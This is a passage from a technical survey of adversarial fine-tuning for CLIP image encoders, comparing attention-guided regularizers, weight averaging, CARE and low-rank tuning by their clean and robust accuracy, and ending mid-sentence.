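PMG-AFT preserves zero-shot classification better than TeCoA but does worse on all four clean tasks, by almost nine points on COCO captions. AGFT, which also matches predictions, is only slightly better than TeCoA on three tasks and worse on VQAv2. FARE and TRAG do much better than all three, and under attack their COCO scores are close to twice as high.

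According to the directional analysis, prediction matching should help little here. LLaVA's language model can use any information in the image features, including differences that no pair of ImageNet class names captures, and prediction matching doesn't penalize drift in those directions. The analysis doesn't explain why PMG-AFT does worse than TeCoA, which has no penalty, even though PMG-AFT's features drifted less in the ViT-B/32 measurements. LLaVA takes its features from a layer before the final embedding, so the damage may be somewhere those measurements don't cover.

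Broad protection against changes in an embedding's direction seems to matter more to FARE's success in LLaVA than preserving the embedding's length. FARE penalizes changes in length, which seemed a likely reason for its large lead over TeCoA. But TRAG's clean scores are about the same as FARE's, even though TRAG works only with embeddings scaled to length one and so doesn't limit changes in length.

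## Does it help to keep the original's attention on the right part of the image?

Feature matching and prediction matching both use one embedding for the whole image, so neither limits changes in which parts of the image provide the evidence for a class. The fine-tuned encoder could keep an image's similarity to "a photo of a goose" while basing it on the water around the bird. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, added penalties that compare the original and fine-tuned encoders region by region. Their method, TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), recovers part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial fine-tuning. They also report a large gain in robustness, but it depends on the attack and on settings that they changed between tests.

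### A map for the correct class

ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-by-224 image into 49 patches, arranged in a 7-by-7 grid, and its last layer produces a feature vector vᵢ for each patch. The text-guided attention of a patch is the inner product of this vector with the embedding of the correct class's prompt t:

aᵢ = vᵢ · g(t)

TGA-ZSR enlarges the grid of 49 values to the size of the image and rescales them to between 0 and 1. In the resulting map for a picture of a goose, the patches that best match "This is a photo of a goose" have values near 1. Although it is called an attention map, it is separate from the attention mechanism inside the network, which controls how the patches exchange information.

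The idea came from attention maps of attacked images. Yu and colleagues show eight pictures that CLIP misclassifies after an attack, including a German shepherd that it labels a rickshaw and a goose that it labels an albatross. For three of the dogs, the map is brightest on the head before the attack and somewhere else afterwards. In two other pictures, the bright area moves to the background.

On average, though, attacks shift the attention only slightly. Two years later, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, compared the attention maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in three sets of ImageNet photographs. Their score is the overlap between map and outline divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Attacks lowered the original CLIP's average score from 0.310 to 0.303, from 0.309 to 0.298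 and from 0.291 to 0.283 on the three sets. Scores are low even on clean images, partly because the maps fade gradually while the outlines are sharp. But the paper also shows clean images on which the original's map misses the object, and a penalty that preserves the original's maps preserves these errors too.

### Two penalties on the map

Write A for the map from the encoder in training and A₀ for the map from the frozen encoder. As before, x is a clean image, z its attacked version and i its correct class. TGA-ZSR's loss for one image is

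L = −log pᵢ(z) + α · ‖A(z) − A₀(x)‖ + β · ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

The attacked-map penalty, weighted by α, pulls the fine-tuned model's attention map of the attacked image towards the original model's map of the clean image. The clean-map penalty, weighted by β, keeps the fine-tuned model's map of the clean image close to the original's. As in PMG-AFT and CAW, the attack maximises only the label term, so a low attacked-map penalty does not guarantee anything about clean images.

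Yu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255, with two PGD steps per image, α = 0.08 and β = 0.05. A training batch took 0.96 seconds, compared with 0.65 for TeCoA and 1.06 for PMG-AFT. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet. The test attack used 100 PGD steps. The original CLIP scores 64.42% on clean images and 4.90% under this attack.

| Loss | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 |
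|---|---|---|
| Label term alone | 44.97 | 29.45 |
| With the attacked-map penalty | 49.96 | 31.71 |
| With both penalties | 56.48 | 41.96 |

The attacked-map penalty recovers 26% of the clean accuracy that the label term loses, and the two penalties together recover 59%. The gain in robust accuracy is harder to understand, because most of it, about ten points, comes from the clean-map penalty, which doesn't involve attacked images.

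To find out whether the text matters, Yu and colleagues replaced their text-guided maps with those of Grad-CAM, a standard method that uses a network's gradients to mark the image regions behind a prediction. Clean accuracy was 45.02% and robust accuracy 29.47%, which they take as evidence for text guidance. However, both figures are within 0.05 points of the results with the label term alone, so the Grad-CAM penalty seems to have had almost no effect on the encoder. That would happen, for example, if no gradient flowed from the maps back to the weights. The experiment can't show that text-guided maps are better until someone repeats it with a Grad-CAM penalty that changes the encoder.

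A similar doubt applies to Yu and colleagues' test of other distances. With a cosine or an L1 distance between the maps, TGA-ZSR did no better than the label term alone. Suppose two maps of 224 by 224 values differ by 0.1 everywhere. Their L2 distance is about 22, so a weight of 0.05 gives a penalty of 1.1, which is large enough to be comparable to the label term. The cosine distance between maps without negative values can't exceed 1, so the same weight would give a penalty of at most 0.05. Unless Yu and colleagues chose new weights for each distance, their test mainly compared different penalty strengths.

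### The lead over PMG-AFT

The main claim for TGA-ZSR is that its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD is 9.58 points higher than PMG-AFT's, at 42.09% against 32.51%. Under AutoAttack, the 2024 paper reports nearly equal accuracy, with 30.86% for TGA-ZSR and 30.78% for PMG-AFT. A rerun in the 2026 paper gives TGA-ZSR 30.77%, just below the 2024 figure for PMG-AFT. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that "for more challenging attacks such as AutoAttack, the improvement remains limited".

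These results come from two different models. For the AutoAttack test, Yu and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR with the clean-map weight lowered from 0.05 to 0.009. The 2026 paper gives the second model's clean accuracy, which is six points below the headline figure. All values in the table are percentages.

| Model | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 45.81 | 28.06 | 26.55 |
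| PMG-AFT | 46.60 | 32.51 | 30.78 |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.05 | 56.44 | 42.09 | not given |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.009 | 50.42 | not given | 30.77 |

The model with the headline clean accuracy recovers 57% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, but it has no published AutoAttack result. The model tested with AutoAttack recovers 25%, and still beats TeCoA by more than four points on both clean accuracy and robustness. It is as robust as PMG-AFT and 3.8 points more accurate on clean images. However, PMG-AFT recovered only 4% of TeCoA's loss in this comparison, compared with 67% in its developers' experiments.

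The 2026 paper also lists results for many combinations of the two weights, and they make the PGD figure look fragile.

| Attacked-map weight α | Clean-map weight β | Clean | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 58.98 | 26.72 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50.42 | 31.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50.69 | 31.43 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 55.96 | 37.28 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 56.44 | 42.09 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 56.88 | 40.16 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 54.63 | 32.31 |
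| 0.1 | 0.1 | 56.26 | 31.10 |

Clean accuracy changes gradually and mostly rises with the clean-map weight. Robust accuracy stays near 31% for most combinations of weights but jumps to about 40% in a narrow region around the chosen combination. Raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers robust accuracy by almost ten points. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this drop, since the standard deviation at the chosen weights is only 0.12 points.

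A real gain in robustness would probably not vanish after such a small change. More likely, PGD fails more often on models from this region. Yu and colleagues picked the weights by testing on held-out TinyImageNet images under PGD, which favours any setting that makes PGD fail, whether or not the model is robust. (They describe the same procedure for the AutoAttack weights, although as described it should have produced only one set of weights.) The model with β = 0.009 lies outside the region. Its PGD accuracy is probably close to 31%, like that of its neighbours in the table, so its accuracy under AutoAttack may be only slightly lower.

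The results at larger perturbations are also suspicious. When the PGD budget rises from 1/255 to 2/255, TGA-ZSR's accuracy falls from 42.09% to 11.48%, below PMG-AFT's 19.64% and TeCoA's 14.20%. It then declines slowly to 5.95% at 8/255, where PMG-AFT has only 0.82%. An attack at 8/255 should fool a model trained at 1/255 on nearly every image. But even the original CLIP, which AutoAttack reduces to 0.09% at 1/255, keeps 14.03% on STL10 against this PGD at 8/255, so the attack evidently misses many weaknesses. At 1/255 its step is as large as the whole budget, so it can't make the finer adjustments that AutoAttack makes by shortening its steps.

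One result supports the headline figure. In 2026, Yu and colleagues designed a separate attack for each method, aimed at both the classification and the method's own penalty. For TGA-ZSR, the attack is meant to raise the scores of wrong classes and move the attention map away from the original model's. TGA-ZSR kept 39.55% accuracy and PMG-AFT 29.82%. This type of attack lowered the accuracy of PMG-AFT, FARE and two other methods slightly more than AutoAttack did, so it isn't weak in general. But Yu and colleagues don't say which weights TGA-ZSR had in this test, and they expect such attacks to need more refinement. Running AutoAttack on the model with β = 0.05 would be the obvious way to settle this. In an independent comparison with ImageNet as the source dataset, Cui and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR was slightly less robust than TeCoA at 1/255.

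### What a map for one text can constrain

The map adds something that a penalty on the whole image's embedding lacks, since it has a separate value for each place in the picture. At each place, however, it measures agreement with a single text. If training changes a patch's feature vector by Δvᵢ, the map value before rescaling changes by g(t) · Δvᵢ. The sum of the squared changes is

Σᵢ ( g(t) · Δvᵢ )² = Σᵢ Δvᵢᵀ ( g(t) g(t)ᵀ ) Δvᵢ

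This is the same kind of quadratic form as for feature and prediction matching. The matrix in the middle puts weight only on the direction of the correct class's text embedding, which is one direction in ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional embedding space.

If "dog" and "wolf" again have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the wolf embedding is 0.8 times the dog embedding plus 0.6 times a unit vector at right angles to it. If every patch of a dog picture drifts by 0.1 along that second vector, the patches' agreement with "dog" doesn't change, so neither does the map for "dog". Their agreement with "wolf" rises by 0.06, three times the 0.02 lead that "dog" might have had. Prediction matching would penalize this drift if "wolf" were on its list, and feature matching would penalize it regardless.

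Rescaling the map to values between 0 and 1 also hides any drop that is equal across all patches. Suppose three patches have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the text, which rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. If an attack lowers all three by 0.05, the rescaled values stay the same. An attack can therefore make a dog much less recognizable without changing its map. The label term has to prevent this, and it does so only for the classes of the source dataset.

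The map is also less closely tied to the prediction than its name suggests. In CLIP's ViT encoders, the embedding used for classification comes from a separate summary vector, and the last layer's patch vectors don't feed into it. Preserving the map perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged prediction. The penalties affect classification only because the patches and the summary vector pass through the same weights. Because the prediction doesn't directly depend on the map, the map is weak evidence of how the network reached it, though the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* describes TGA-ZSR as a move from supervising "behavior" to supervising "thought".

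Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, criticize training methods that pull attacked images towards the correct class's text and disregard the images' similarities to neighbouring classes. They include TGA-ZSR and FARE among these methods. FARE uses no class texts, so their category is too broad, but the criticism applies well to an attention map computed for a single text. Their method, UCAT, compares the clean and attacked predictions over all listed classes. It treats each similarity as an amount of evidence for a class. Because the softmax discards the total amount of evidence, UCAT preserves that total as well as the proportions.

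Results on individual datasets roughly match this analysis. The table gives clean accuracy in percent from Yu and colleagues' experiments, using the main version of TGA-ZSR.

| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA | TGA-ZSR | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 88.06 | 66.14 | 86.46 | 87.58 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 57.26 | 40.54 | 51.99 | 49.91 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.89 | 35.11 | 57.59 | 70.02 |
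| Stanford Cars | 52.02 | 24.65 | 36.62 | 44.35 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 65.47 | 38.75 | 48.08 | 57.10 |

On CIFAR10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, FARE and TGA-ZSR both recover more than 90% of the accuracy that TeCoA loses. On dishes, cars and flowers, where the classes resemble one another, FARE recovers around 70% and TGA-ZSR between 35% and 46%. One would expect an attention map for a single text to protect least on these datasets, because the map for "sports car" would stay the same if the model's features drifted from one make of car toward another. The comparison is confounded, though, because FARE stayed closer to the original model in general and was much less robust here, with 18.25% accuracy under PGD.

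### The later version

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tried to correct the original's misplaced attention before preserving it. Their method, Comp-TGA, computes a second map from the prompt "This is not a photo of a [class]", which is meant to mark the background. It then multiplies the class map by one minus the background map. A patch with 0.9 in the class map and 0.1 in the background map gets 0.81, while a patch with 0.4 and 0.8 gets 0.08. The two penalties now compare these combined maps but are otherwise unchanged.

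The combined maps fit the objects better. On the smallest of the three sets of outlined photographs, they raise the original CLIP's overlap score from 0.310 to 0.363. But attacks hardly affect this score, which also averages 0.363 on attacked images. This is a problem for the explanation behind both methods, which is that attacks work by shifting attention and the penalties work by shifting it back. If attacks don't shift the map on average, the attacked-map penalty should have little to correct.

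The ablation also shows that the attacked-map penalty does little in Comp-TGA. With a clean-map weight of 0.1 and no attacked-map penalty, Comp-TGA scores 55.19% on clean images and 42.69% under PGD. Adding the attacked-map penalty raises these scores by only 0.25 and 1.77 points. Without that penalty, lowering the clean-map weight to 0.01 reduces the scores to 45.22% and 29.58%, about the same as with the label term alone. Comp-TGA is less sensitive than TGA-ZSR to small changes around its chosen weights, but nearly all of its gain still comes from the clean-map penalty, which doesn't use attacked images.

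Comp-TGA doesn't close the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. It scores 44.46% under PGD, with 55.44% clean accuracy, but 31.41% under AutoAttack, only 0.63 points above PMG-AFT. The AutoAttack score again comes from a version with a lower clean-map weight, which has only 48.94% clean accuracy. At 2/255, Comp-TGA scores 15.20% under PGD, still below PMG-AFT.

Yu and colleagues also tested both methods on object detection, which depends directly on where objects are. A separate network proposed boxes, and CLIP chose the box that best matched each class name. On clean images, the average overlap with the true boxes was 0.469 for both attention methods and 0.455 for PMG-AFT. Under attacks at 8/255, these scores fell to about 0.46 and 0.448. PMG-AFT classifies fewer than one in a hundred images correctly at that budget, yet its overlap score drops by less than 0.01, so the score is weak evidence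 of robustness.

No other group seems to have developed the approach further. An October 2026 overview by Cui and colleagues of methods guided by the original model lists TGA-ZSR as the only one that preserves attention. CAW, which combines a feature penalty with a prediction penalty, has better results at 1/255 and uses less memory. Naghavian and Tavassolipour left ImageNet out of their averages. On the remaining 15 datasets, the AutoAttack-tested version of TGA-ZSR has a mean clean accuracy of 51.1% and a mean robust accuracy of 31.5%, Comp-TGA has 49.7% and 32.2%, and CAW, which uses no attention maps, has 53.75% and 33.51%.

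## Can averaging the weights of the original and the robust encoder recover accuracy?

The penalties described so far act during training, so a developer who wants a different balance between clean and robust accuracy has to train again. Weight interpolation works after training. It takes two encoders with the same architecture, the original CLIP encoder and an adversarially fine-tuned one, and averages them parameter by parameter:

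θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_robust

θ(α) is the original encoder at α = 0 and the robust one at α = 1. A developer fine-tunes once, computes θ(α) at values such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, measures clean and robust accuracy at each, and chooses one. The result is a single encoder of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute. The search does take some compute, because the developer has to attack each averaged encoder separately. Images that fool the original or the robust encoder may not fool an averaged one, and reusing them would overstate its robustness.

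There is little evidence on averaging the weights of a robust CLIP encoder with those of the original, and most of it is discouraging. Averaging several robust models has worked better.

### When the average of two networks works

A network with only two weights shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so f(x) = abx. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both compute 2x, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), computes 2.25x. In general, if the endpoints differ by Δa in the first weight and Δb in the second, the averaged network's multiplier differs from the average of the two multipliers by

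−α(1 − α) · Δa · Δb

The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the endpoints because the two differences are multiplied together. For example, the weights (1.1, 1.82) also compute about 2x, but they are about a seventh as far from (1, 2) as (2, 1) is. Using them as the second endpoint reduces the error at the midpoint to 0.005. The error is 1.125 if the second endpoint is (4, 0.5). If it is (−1, −2), the midpoint is (0, 0) and the network outputs zero for every input.

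CLIP's encoder stacks many layers of such products, with nonlinear functions between them. Averaging it with a fine-tuned copy can work because the copy starts from the same weights and usually stays close to them. Adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights further than ordinary fine-tuning does, so averaging should produce a larger error.

Averaging the weights of CLIP and its fine-tuned copy sometimes produces a model that performs badly, even after ordinary fine-tuning. Abdollahpour's *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* tried to predict these failures from sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The sharpness of the whole network did not predict them reliably. The sharpness of certain layers, which the paper calls stragglers, tracked the averaged model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, and making those layers sparser reduced the failures.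 Whether averaging works therefore depends on more than the distance between the two models' weights, and a few layers may decide it.

### Success on natural images

Wortsman and colleagues (2021) introduced this use of averaging for CLIP in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, under the name WiSE-FT. They studied changes in the kind of image rather than attacks. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but can lower it on related images that differ from the training photographs, such as sketches or objects in unusual poses. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones largely removed this tradeoff. Wortsman and colleagues report accuracy 4 to 6 points above earlier methods on five such variants of ImageNet, and a gain of 1.6 points on ImageNet itself.

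Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model's accuracy was above the straight line between the two endpoint accuracies at every α, on ImageNet and on all five variants. On each dataset, some value of α also gave an averaged model that was more accurate than both endpoints.

This need not happen under attack. On natural images, both endpoints are good classifiers that make partly different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. On attacked images, the original CLIP is right almost never, and has little to contribute. It may even do harm. If the endpoints are close enough for averaging to work well, the averaged encoder's embedding is roughly the average of the two embeddings:

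f_α(x) ≈ (1 − α) f₀(x) + α f₁(x)

An attack then moves the averaged encoder's embedding by (1 − α) times the original's displacement plus α times the robust encoder's. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 moved the original ViT-L/14's embeddings by about 30 units. If the same attacks moved the robust encoder's embeddings by 5 units, the original's share alone could still move the average by 6 units at α = 0.8. An attacker who knows the averaged weights can target that share.

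### The trade-off under attack

The most direct evidence comes from Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, who merged CLIP models using task vectors. A task vector v is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. Adding two of them to the original gives

θ = θ_original + λ₁ v_clean + λ₂ v_robust

where v_clean comes from ordinary fine-tuning and v_robust from adversarial fine-tuning. With λ₁ = 0, this is the same as weight interpolation with α = λ₂. Plain merging, according to *Tug-of-War No More*, produces a nearly linear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because it scales all weights equally, including those on which the two goals conflict.

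A linear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is worse than what the regularizers achieve. For three published comparisons, the last column of the table shows the robust accuracy that an average of CLIP and TeCoA would have if it lay on the straight line between them and matched the regularized encoder's clean accuracy. These values are calculated from the endpoint accuracies, not measured. All values in the table are percentages.

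| Regularized encoder | Clean | Robust | Robust accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, ViT-L/14, attacked at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.3 |
| PMG-AFT, ViT-B/32, AutoAttack at 1/255 | 55.7 | 17.9 | 4.6 |
| AGFT, ViT-B/32, PGD at 1/255 | 61.4 | 46.6 | 23.1 |

In each case, the average would have at most half the regularized encoder's robustness. A real curve could lie well above the line, as it does for WiSE-FT, but it would have to be 13 to 23 points above it to match these methods. Dong and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on clean images as the clean endpoint, and the estimate also assumes that their finding holds when the original CLIP is used instead.

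Dong and colleagues' own method, PISTOLE, is meant to move off the line by treating some weights differently from others. According to Papernotes' summary of *Tug-of-War No More*, it uses masks based on gradient stability to suppress the weights on which the two task vectors conflict. PISTOLE works with already fine-tuned models, so it needs no retraining.

Wang and colleagues included weight interpolation in a plot of mean clean accuracy against mean robust accuracy over their 16 datasets. It falls short of PMG-AFT, which they describe as better than every other method in the plot on both measures. This is weak evidence against averaging, because the plot shows interpolation as a single point and the accompanying discussion doesn't give its α. Varying α produces a whole curve from one training run, and other points on that curve might come closer to PMG-AFT. A developer could also combine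 the two methods by averaging the original encoder with PMG-AFT's instead of TeCoA's, which would be just as easy and would start from a better endpoint.

### Different treatment for early and late layers

If robustness depended on only some layers, there would be no need to average all of them. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether it does by replacing the original CLIP's layers with those of FARE or TeCoA one after another, starting at the input. This amounts to setting α to 1 for the replaced layers and 0 for the rest.

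On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, the original encoder had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing only its first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, with FARE's version raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On Flowers102, which was not part of the fine-tuning, both clean and robust accuracy gradually fell as the replacement went deeper. If that pattern is general, a hybrid of robust early layers and original late layers would have higher clean and robust accuracy than the complete robust encoder.

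Nie and colleagues also found that FARE's first layer, compared with CLIP's, amplifies broad shapes and suppresses fine detail, where they expect most of an attack's changes to be. The output of the next attention block then barely depends on its input. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 in the robust encoder and 0.37 in the original.

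The 80.7% needs checking, however. At the same budget, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* lists 64.1% for a complete FARE encoder on Caltech101, a similar but smaller dataset. The datasets and perhaps the FARE models differ, but a hybrid that consists mostly of original CLIP layers should not be so much harder to attack than a full FARE encoder. The attack may have worked less well on the hybrids than on an ordinary encoder. A test with an attack designed for the hybrids would show whether they are robust.

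Nie and colleagues used these findings to build R-Adapt, which keeps all of CLIP's original weights. It blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed signal, which it can learn from about 2,000 images, to the first attention block. They report that it beats FARE by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 points under attack, averaged over 16 datasets. Because R-Adapt changes so little of the network, the clean gain is plausible, but the robustness gain is more surprising.

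### Averages of robust models

Averaging has a better record when the endpoints are both robust, or at least descend from a robust model. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, worked with ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. They trained one classifier to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. They then fine-tuned copies of it briefly for other goals, such as resisting attacks that limit the sum of all changes, or simply classifying clean images. A "soup" is a weighted sum of the resulting weights:

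θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

On ImageNet, moving the weights from the robust classifier towards its clean copy gave a smooth trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Some weight mixtures, called soups, were more robust than the classifier trained specifically against the attack being tested. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture for resisting the original type of attack put 90% of the weight on the original robust model and 10% on a copy fine-tuned against another type. On ImageNet, the best mixture put more than 100% on the original model and a negative weight on the copy, so it lay beyond the original model on the line through the two.

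Training on several types of attack at once can still work better. On CIFAR-10, the best soup of three models classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three types of attack, while a model trained on all three reached 47.2%. But Croce and colleagues could change the soup's balance without further training.

They also compared averaging weights with averaging outputs. They searched 460 mixtures of four models on eight datasets (ImageNet and variants of it with natural changes). The best single soup had a mean accuracy of 59.46%. Running all four models and averaging their predictions gave 60.02% but took four times as much computation. On ImageNet, the soup scored 82.49% and the robust classifier scored 76.88%, but this comparison involved no attacks, so it doesn't show how much robustness the soup kept.

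These results carry over to CLIP only in part. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a robust model towards clean accuracy, and they note that brief fine-tuning doesn't work well in the other direction, from a non-robust classifier. CLIP starts out non-robust. TeCoA and FARE still make it fairly robust in two passes through ImageNet, but the fine-tuned encoder probably ends up further from its starting point than Croce and colleagues' fine-tuned models did.

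RiFT, the method in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu et al., 2023), also starts from an adversarially trained model. It finds the part of the network whose weights matter least for robustness by measuring how much harm the worst small change to each part can do. It fine-tunes only that part, then interpolates between the adversarially trained and fine-tuned weights. For CLIP, the equivalent would be to make the encoder robust first and then restore the original's behaviour in the layers that matter least for robustness. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that these would be the late layers.

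### CARE

CARE, whose developers include several of the researchers behind *Tug-of-War No More*, averages weights during training. After every training step, it mixes the weights of its TeCoA-based network (the label expert) and its FARE-based network (the feature expert) into a third set:

θ_CARE ← β θ_CARE + (1 − β) [ γ θ_label + (1 − γ) θ_feature ]

CARE therefore combines the experts' weights rather than their outputs, and only the third network is needed after training. With γ = 0.5, both experts count equally. With β = 0.999, the formula is a moving average over roughly the last 1,000 steps. θ_CARE starts at the original CLIP's weights, but after all 20,000 steps their share is 0.999^20,000, about two billionths. CARE is thus an average of two robust encoders, and the original CLIP limits drift only through FARE's loss, which uses the original's embeddings as targets.

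The two experts could drift too far apart for their average to work. The CARE paper describes this problem in Generalist, an earlier framework that merges an expert for clean accuracy with one for robustness. Generalist periodically overwrites both experts with the merged weights, while CARE adds a term to each expert's loss. On clean images, one term pushes the feature expert's class scores toward the label expert's, and the other pushes the label expert's embeddings toward the feature expert's. According to a theorem in the paper, these terms pull the experts' weights together when they are already close. But matching outputs can't guarantee a good average, because the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the two-weight network produce identical outputs and their midpoint produces a wrong one. The experts' common starting point and the small steps of fine-tuning probably help as much as the added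 terms.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14. The last three columns are means over the 13 zero-shot datasets from the original comparison of TeCoA and FARE. In that comparison, the original CLIP scores 73.1% on clean images.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
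| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| CARE | 2/255 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 48.1 | 30.3 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 4/255 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 34.5 |

After training at 2/255, CARE recovers 27% of the zero-shot accuracy on clean images that TeCoA loses, about half of what FARE recovers, but it is clearly more robust than either. After training at 4/255, CARE is ahead in every column and recovers 42% of the loss, compared with 37% for FARE. Its lead over FARE is only one or two points on the zero-shot datasets but larger on ImageNet, where FARE is weak.

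The experts' scores at the end of training show more directly that averaging the weights of robust CLIP encoders can give accuracy well above the mean of the encoders' own accuracies. At 4/255, the label expert had a zero-shot accuracy of 50.5% on clean images and 28.4% under attack, and the feature expert had 61.4% and 33.3%. The means are 56.0% and 30.9%, but the merged encoder scored 62.2% and 34.5%, better than either expert.

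Some of that gain may come from averaging weights over the course of training rather than from combining two kinds of expert. Croce and colleagues note that this averaging is known to improve both the clean accuracy and the robustness of a single model. CARE uses it, but the TeCoA and FARE encoders in the comparison do not. A moving average of the feature expert alone would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

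In the ablations with ViT-B/32 at 4/255, the added loss terms had a rather modest effect. Replacing them with Generalist's periodic overwriting hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on clean images (49.2% against 49.1%) and lowered it from 25.6% to 25.0% under attack. CARE also spends the first half of each training attack on a change to the image that both experts share, and this mattered more for clean accuracy. Removing it lowered clean accuracy to 47.2%, slightly below FARE's 47.6% in the same setup, but raised robust accuracy to 25.9%.

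In LLaVA, with encoders trained at 2/255, CARE did worse than FARE on clean images but better under attack. On clean images, its mean captioning score was 87.2 against FARE's 90.5, and its mean question-answering accuracy was 46.8% against 51.8%. Under attack at 2/255, its captioning score was 43.2 against 41.6, and its question-answering accuracy was 29.4% against 24.8%. CARE took 83 hours to train, compared with 50 for FARE, and used about twice as much memory.

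### Limits on the weights during training

A developer can also limit the change in weights while training, by adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ_original‖² to the loss. This is closely related to averaging. For a single weight, let the robust loss rise by ½h(θ − θ_robust)² as the weight moves away from its best value, and let the penalty be ½λ(θ − θ_original)². Their sum is smallest at

θ = (h θ_robust + λ θ_original) / (h + λ)

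which is weight interpolation with α = h/(h + λ). The difference is that α now varies between weights. With λ = 1, a weight that matters a lot for robustness (h = 9) goes 90% of the way to its robust value, while one that matters little (h = 0.25) goes only 20%. Ordinary weight interpolation moves both by the same fraction. In principle, then, the penalty can keep more robustness for the same distance from the original.

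The penalty on weight distance is a poor measure of damage to the network's output. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 2) to (2, 1) leaves the output unchanged. Moving from (1, 2) to (1, 0.59) covers the same distance and incurs the same penalty, but cuts the output by 70%. Feature and prediction matching avoid this problem because they measure the output directly.

Wang and colleagues object to constraints on weights for a different reason. They accept that interpolation and methods such as Mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their original values during training, would reduce overfitting in adversarial fine-tuning, but they consider these methods limited because neither aims at zero-shot robustness. They give no results for a weight penalty, so their claim is untested for that kind of constraint. The closest evidence is the FARE run with a lower learning rate, which gained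 clean accuracy and lost some robustness.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) restricts the form of the change and not its size. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product is the update:

W = W₀ + BA

A rank-4 update to a 768 by 768 matrix, as in ViT-B/32, has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies such low-rank updates to CLIP in a method called AdvCLIP-LoRA. On eight datasets, with ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, it reports much better robustness against PGD and a simpler one-step attack, with little effect on clean accuracy.

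Those experiments gave the model a few labelled images of the classes it would later classify, so they measure accuracy on the fine-tuning task, not zero-shot accuracy. Training few values does not guarantee good zero-shot accuracy. Visual prompt tuning also trains few values, yet Wang and colleagues found it worse for zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning. The product BA can also be large enough to ruin the embeddings of images unlike the training images. Scaling it down afterwards, to W₀ + αBA, would be weight interpolation again, and each α would still need testing under attack.

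## Can better texts and training data do the regularizer's work?

TeCoA's loss uses only class names as text, so it doesn't rise if the encoder stops representing the beach in a photograph of a dog. Several groups have tried to remove this cause of forgetting instead of adding a penalty for forgetting. If each image's text also mentioned the beach and the dog's collar, an encoder that stopped representing them would match images to texts less well, and the loss would discourage the forgetting.

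If this argument is right, better texts should preserve clean accuracy even without a penalty. Most of the experiments can't test that, because they add better texts to a loss that already contains a penalty. They show only how much the texts contribute beyond the penalty.

### Captions instead of class names

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* introduces QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), which uses a separate caption for each ImageNet image. The vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B wrote the captions, each about 50 words long, which is roughly as much as CLIP's text encoder accepts. Captioning took ten days on two GPUs, while fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 with the captions took ten hours on one.

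For a batch of N images with captions t₁ to t_N, the loss is

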